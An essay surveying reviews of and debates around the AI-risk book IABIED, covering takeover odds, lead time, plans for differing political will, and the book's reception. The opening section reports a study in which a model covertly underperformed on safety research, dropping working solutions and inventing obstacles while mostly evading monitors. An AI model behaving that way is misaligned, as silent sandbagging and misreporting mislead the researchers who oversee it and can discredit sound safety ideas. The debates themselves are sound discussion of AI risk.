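The plan also requires the AIs to do their honest best, and there is now evidence that one did not. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it drop solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it did noticeably worse when they described the work as safety research than when they described it as capabilities research. The company's automated monitors mostly missed this.

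This counts against relying on AI researchers, at least for now. Much of the work is attacking safeguards or training models to evade monitors, and the model's effort dropped when it had ethical doubts about such tasks. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A silent failure is worse for the plan than a refusal, because researchers may conclude that a promising idea doesn't work.

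On the other hand, people found the behaviour in a model well short of ASI and could measure it, which is the kind of warning Shlegeris expects in the years before ASI. It is less certain whether they can act on it, since OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no such gap, so the behaviour seems to be new with the stronger model. Shlegeris had said that a steady run of such surprises would change his mind. This is only one case, but it counts in Yudkowsky's favour.

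### How much time a good outcome needs

A long exchange under the review, apparently between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Greenblatt, shows how much of the dispute is about time. Habryka wrote that he had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things turn out well without something like coordination not to build ASI "for quite a while". He thought there was something like a 5 to 15 per cent chance that people might get lucky and use AIs to arrange such coordination, but that relying on this was a terrible plan. Greenblatt found this view "pretty wild" and asked whether the problem was that AIs of roughly human ability would inevitably scheme, or that even trustworthy ones, given a year, would fail to align a somewhat more capable successor.

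Habryka's main worry was the feedback loop in which AIs improve AIs. He thought that if systems like today's automated their own development at a thousand times human speed, the result was extremely unlikely to be aligned with humanity. He expected sensible human-level AIs to first agree with one another, and with AIs at other companies, not to build anything much smarter.

Greenblatt was less worried about the loop. He thought computing power might limit progress on capabilities more than it limits alignment work, in which case AIs that are already aligned and wise could keep up. Even if takeoff happened at its default speed, with only about 5 per cent of resources going to well-chosen alignment work beyond what was commercially useful, he put the chance of a misaligned takeover at maybe 50 per cent. He called this a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, though a reader without his background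 may see it as an excellent argument for a halt.

Both thought there was about a 25 per cent chance of more than a year of lead time, which is the time a leading developer or government can spend on safety before rivals catch up. Habryka concluded that a plan that needs that year fails in the other three quarters of cases. If Greenblatt's 50 per cent risk applies in all of those cases, the overall risk would still be 37.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.50), even if an extra year removed the risk entirely wherever it was available.

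When Habryka asked for a realistic story, Greenblatt offered one in which the US government and the leading companies first try to gain "several additional years" for safety work. The story then follows the plan for automated alignment research, using AIs about as capable as top human experts. In it, making these AIs trustworthy turns out not to be very hard, because good behaviour carries over to new tasks fairly well.

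Habryka said that several additional years was definitely "quite a while". Greenblatt answered that if several years counted, they were probably closer to agreement, though he had imagined everything in the story fitting into two years of lead time. He also expected that ten years might be much harder to get than two, and that aligning the next, somewhat stronger AI might be easier than gaining more time. Habryka thought a longer pause would be easier. They agreed that more time would help, but still disagreed about how much people need and how hard it would be to get.

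### Plans for more or less political will

The plan Greenblatt promised seems to be *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025, which sets out plans for different amounts of political will. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and gives perhaps ten extra years. In Plan B, the US government treats a lead for American companies as a top security priority, and there are one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the government does not help in this way, but a leading company is willing to use its own lead of some months for safety work. In Plan D, the leading company does not take the danger very seriously, but a small group of its employees does and looks for what it can do with few resources.

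This makes the disagreement over Part 3 look narrower. MIRI's agreement and Plan A both require governments to slow AI down together, and differ mainly in how far AI may advance. Redwood's search for measures that would take a reckless company little money or effort belongs to Plan D. Someone could favour Plan A if it were available and still work only on Plan D. But if too few people argue for Plan A, it is less likely to become available.

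The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has since taken a position between Shlegeris and the book. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers don't think people can hold off superintelligence for good, but do think they can slow it down until the world is ready. A supplement to the scenario, marked as a very rough draft, covers the case where governments do much less. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the supplement's advice on what a responsible company should do in a Plan C world, and how to adjust if events turn out differently.

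No government had adopted a halt by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counts three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

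## Other reactions to the book and Shlegeris's later view

Shlegeris liked the book's explanation of the danger, rejected its thesis and disliked its call for a halt, but still wanted people to read it. Other reviewers combined these four judgements differently. Nearly all of them already worried about AI risk, so they had to guess how newcomers would react to the book.

### Seven other reviewers

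Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes closest to the authors' view. In his *Book Review* he accepts their thesis, with its caveats, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". He considers the book the best treatment for non-experts he has seen and encourages everyone to read it. He does not endorse a ban now, but he wants governments to start building the ability to agree on a treaty and enforce it, in case they need one.

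In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what the authors say but thinks they prove less than they claim. By her count, they argue at length for three premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. She thinks they barely defend two other premises they need: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper finished the book as unsure as before whether people can shape an AI's wants well enough to survive. She still thinks that a democratic society should forbid companies from building superintelligence and should work with other countries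 to stop it everywhere, though she doubts that the world will agree without proof of the danger.

Piper's case for a ban requires only a serious risk that companies have no right to impose on everyone else, so Shlegeris's objection to the book's unqualified thesis doesn't apply to it.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* is the harshest of the seven reviews. Collier edits *Asterisk* magazine and takes AI risk seriously, but she found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and tells newcomers to read those instead. Her main criticism is that the authors' conclusions have stayed the same since about 2008, although the technology has changed completely. For example, the book argues that AIs will have alien goals because engineers grow them through training instead of designing them by hand. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that engineers *would*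 design them by hand. This is good evidence that the stated argument is not what convinced him, though the conclusion could still be true of both kinds of AI.

Collier reports that Scott Alexander, like Mowshowitz, recommends the book to general readers but is much less certain of its main premise. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), an audio version of Alexander's review, begins by recounting that when he was making grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the people who are confused, are looking for the least bad incremental steps, and think there is perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander also worried that the Sable story sounds like science fiction and depends too much on the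 parallel-running technique.

William MacAskill posted a short review on X and later explained his position on LessWrong. He was disappointed, mainly because he had expected the authors' strongest arguments and the ones he found were worse. He thinks the evolution analogy is fine for giving laypeople the gist of training but bad for judging how hard alignment is. He puts the risk at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each help a little. He thought a halt was extremely unlikely, and possibly harmful if governments stopped the leading developers and gave the laggards time to catch up.

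Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, thinks the authors outline their arguments decently but finds the writing painful. He complains of smugness, tortured sentences and five misplaced pages on nuclear reactors. Shlegeris disagreed with him about the sentences, though Shlegeris was listening to the audiobook and is a great fan of Yudkowsky's fiction. Hashim agrees that people must at some point stop advancing AI until they can make it safe, but he wants much more explanation of why policymakers should choose these "draconian" measures. He also asks why an ASI would exterminate humans when humans keep monkeys around. A commenter answered that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species.

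Darren McKee wrote his own review after the exchange with Shlegeris about *Uncontrollable*. He called IABIED decent but too short, noting that its audiobook runs a little over six hours and his own runs more than ten. He would have replaced the parables about aliens with everyday examples, such as food poisoning to explain risk. He found the eight-chip limit almost laughable as presented, and asked why the authors did not propose five or ten more palatable measures. Piper, who did not have a competing book, made a similar complaint about missing explanation.

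| Reviewer | Well explained? | Thesis right? | Halt the right demand? | Should the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Parts 1 and 2, yes | Not as argued | No, prefers smaller measures | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Probably | Not yet, but prepare for one | Yes |
| Alexander | Dislikes the Sable story | Much less certain | Prefers incremental steps | Yes |
| Piper | Often not | Not proved | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes, if they doubt AI could defeat people |
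| MacAskill | Arguments disappointing | No | No | Unsure the message does good |
| Collier | No | No | No | No, read the old posts |
| Hashim | Arguments decent, prose poor | Danger real, extinction not shown | At some point, details unjustified | No clear recommendation |
| McKee | Too brief | Danger real, case too thin | Not on the case given | Not as a first book |

### MIRI's side replies

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to MacAskill at length. He read MacAskill as more or less calling on governments to stand by while companies race to superintelligence, based on several optimistic premises. Bensinger argued that even someone 90 per cent confident that all the premises hold would be accepting a one in ten chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds.

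MacAskill replied that he did not believe this. He wants to slow the period in which AIs rapidly improve AIs, and he would welcome monitoring of computing power because it gives society more options. Shlegeris had already told Bensinger that the description was a "ridiculous straw man", and Bensinger published their conversation. Shlegeris thought the mistake reflected a habit at MIRI, where people often hear a critic say that some feature of the world will probably make things fine and think the critic is offering a plan guaranteed to work.

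Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but he still thought MacAskill had been cagey. He also thought most readers of a post with over a hundred thousand views would never guess how much the two sides agreed on, including that the companies are reckless and that governments should get involved. He said those points matter far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20 to 50 per cent or something worse. Shlegeris accepted that such weaker claims matter most for decisions, but argued that the book emphasises a stronger claim, which he and MacAskill reject, and that a reviewer may fairly respond to it. A comment in the same discussion, apparently also by Shlegeris, describes the option to slow AI down later as "extremely valuable".

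Bensinger insisted that the book treats current alignment research as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this still leaves the question of how anyone can be so sure the research is insufficient, even with extra time and help from AIs of about human ability, that they conclude only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, was friendlier in *Max Harms's Shortform*, where he thanked MacAskill for the review and agreed that the evolution analogy is of limited value. His reply to Collier, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is more combative. Collier had said that the whole book depends on AI improving itself explosively, and that the authors hardly defend this idea. Harms pointed out that Sable cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost, because the authors wanted to show that their argument works without an explosion.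 He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft but still get only one try.

Collier responded in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She conceded that her wording had been too extreme, but still thought the book's story needs a radical break between the first AI of general human ability and earlier systems. In the story, the AI Sable wakes up overnight with a wholly new ability and desire to escape. Harms is right that people get only one encounter with the first AI capable of defeating them. But his asteroid analogy doesn't show how well weaker systems would have prepared them, which is the point Shlegeris disputes under the name "tricky hypothesis 2".

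### Whether the critics agree

In a later comment under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris wrote that he had come to see it as "a bigger problem" that the book's core thesis was wrong. He found it annoying that people like him who recommend the book have to add that the issue is real but the book is overblown and skips important steps.

Vaniver wondered whether he should indulge that annoyance. Soares had recently said he wished people who accept all but one part of the book would argue with those who accept all but a different part. Vaniver suspected that the critics' objections barely overlapped, in which case they mostly agreed with the thesis and differed on nuance. Shlegeris disagreed, saying his core complaints were very similar to those of MacAskill, Piper and most of the people whose ideas on AI safety he moderately respects.

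Vaniver then compared the three point by point, using one text each from MacAskill and Piper. MacAskill complained about the evolution analogy, Shlegeris liked it despite its gaps, and Piper did not discuss it. MacAskill doubted there was much evidence that AIs would try to take over, whereas Vaniver thought the other two expected at least one capable AI to try. Vaniver found no specific point on which all three agreed. They came closest to agreeing that the book is not explicit or convincing enough about aligning AI step by step as it improves.

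That near miss is closer to Shlegeris's main complaint than Vaniver allows. Shlegeris objects that the authors ignore how the world may change before superintelligence. MacAskill says they skip the crucial period between roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. Piper says they don't show that waiting for more signs would be too dangerous, and that their weakest idea is that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. All three think the authors have not justified near-certainty because they have not dealt with the years before superintelligence. They differ on how much this matters, since Piper would attempt a ban anyway.

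Shlegeris replied that he had talked with both of them a lot and that they held similar positions but emphasised different disagreements. The one exception he named was that he is less confident than Piper that AIs could replace a superintelligence without pursuing goals of their own. MacAskill lists Shlegeris among the people who share his broad strategic picture, though Shlegeris's estimate of the chance of takeover, 35 per cent, is several times MacAskill's.

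Soares's wish has a logical basis. Suppose an argument has five steps and each of five critics rejects a different one. Each step then has the support of four critics, and if the majority is right about every step, the conclusion follows even though no critic believes it. If all five reject the same step, the majority view counts against the argument. The three critics here are closer to the second case.

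People also disagreed about whether allies should air such objections at all. In the discussion under *This is a review of the reviews*, one commenter wanted "scouts who are willing to act like soldiers from time to time", and another asked whether the critics intended to promote the book. A critic answered that they had recommended it to acquaintances and would leave out the nitpicking on a public platform. Shlegeris recommended the book publicly but included his objections, which helps readers decide what to believe, though it makes the recommendation less useful as advertising.

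### The book as persuasion

Before publication, MIRI chief executive Malo Bourgon announced endorsements from people outside the field, including former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and security expert Bruce Schneier. One commenter called this filtered evidence, because a publisher can approach many famous people and print only the praise. Someone involved in the campaign replied that MIRI had sent out few copies and received hardly any negative reactions, though some people who disliked the book may not have answered.

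Shlegeris said in the same thread that he would be surprised if the book persuaded more than a few of the sceptics who had already expressed opinions on the subject. He thought the authors were bad at writing for thoughtful sceptics and seemed uninterested in doing so, and that many sceptics were unreasonable anyway. Greenblatt was a little more hopeful, since the authors had used test readers and tried much harder than usual to persuade. But he expected people with detailed views to find that the book did not address their disagreements. He guessed that its real audience was people who had not thought much about the topic.

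A third commenter thought Shlegeris's category was too broad, since it includes people who once gave an opinion in an interview. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had dismissed the risk when pressed, but took it more seriously after thinking about it more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is another awkward case. He remained sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, but endorsed the book and said its proposals deserved serious consideration.

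Shlegeris also worried about the authors as spokesmen, because he expected them to be less likeable and persuasive in unscripted settings than in the book. He said they know little about practical machine learning and sometimes come across to researchers as "blowhards". He didn't want important decision-makers to take their advice, though he said much depended on whom they displaced. He thought a more reasonable author might now miss the chance to write such a book, but after reading this one, he found it hard to imagine a much better one.

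Vaniver doubted that authors displace one another in this way. He thought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had increased the appetite for books on the subject, and that IABIED would do the same for books by authors who disagree with it. He offered to help fund rival books and asked whether Shlegeris knew anyone more reasonable who was willing to write one. The reviews slightly support his argument, because the book gave Piper and Collier an occasion to put their own views to the public.

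Some reactions also consider how extreme the message should be. Alexander observes that the incrementalists and MIRI each believe their own message and also think it is better publicity. Piper reports Yudkowsky's argument that warning of the end of life on Earth and then asking for voluntary audits sounds absurd, whereas asking for a ban does not. She has no idea who is right about public opinion. MacAskill fears that people will hear only the demand for a ban, decide that it will never happen and give up on AI safety. He once tried to interest someone rich enough to double philanthropic spending on the field, but the conversation failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and found that idea dumb.

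In a comment under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Gunnar Zarncke guessed that another carefully hedged warning had a 5 per cent chance of tipping opinion, while a shocking book had a 50 per cent chance of starting a large public discussion. If the shock failed, he argued, people could still try the careful version. But starting a large discussion achieves less than tipping opinion, so the two percentages are not comparable, and MacAskill's donor suggests that a failed shock can make the careful version harder. Raemon also objected, because he thought Shlegeris and Yudkowsky would both say shocking things only if they believed them, so Yudkowsky would have found a different title if he held Shlegeris's views.

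### Shlegeris's later view

Shlegeris first described the book's reception so far as mixed but "leaning positive". He later edited his review to say that results were mixed and that reviews from people familiar with AI risk were fairly negative. Those people were not the book's intended audience.

In December 2025 he judged the whole effort less favourably. It seemed to him that the book had not affected public perception of AI risk much compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published online that April. The scenario describes how AIs might take over AI research within a few years. It has one ending in which the race continues and the AIs kill everyone, and another in which developers slow down.

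His reasoning was mostly about costs and benefits. He had always thought that giving Yudkowsky and his colleagues more influence in AI safety would have large downsides. Before publication, he thought promoting the book was worthwhile because MIRI had some chance of drawing a great deal of attention to the danger. Once the book had done less well than seemed possible, the benefit no longer outweighed the harm he thought Yudkowsky did within the field. He now guessed, for instance, that MIRI's governance researchers would do more good elsewhere, unless their association with Yudkowsky brought them prominence. Conversations had also lowered his opinion of the book, but he said this was not a big factor.

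He said that he was not confident in this judgement, had spent only a few hours discussing it, and would not have shared it publicly if Yudkowsky's behaviour had not recently angered him.

A MIRI employee in the exchange was puzzled, because the review had been much warmer and Shlegeris had struggled to imagine a better book. Shlegeris said that many people would have done a *somewhat* better job, which is consistent with the review, where he doubted only that anyone would write a *much* better one. The employee also said that many people at MIRI consider a halt the best hope and would be unhappy at organisations, such as Redwood, that do not support work towards one. The employee agreed that *AI 2027* had so far had more visible impact, but expected more from the book in future and was watching its sales, readership and whether universities assigned it.

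By then the scenario had been out for eight months and the book for three, so the comparison favoured *AI 2027*. Strong early orders surprised some of the publisher's staff, and the book became a best-seller, but sales don't show whether it changed readers' minds. Public concern about AI is also hard to attribute to the book, because two polls that predate its publication found that much of the public was already worried. Piper cites a Pew survey in which 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 per cent more excited than concerned. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of British voters supported laws against creating ASI.
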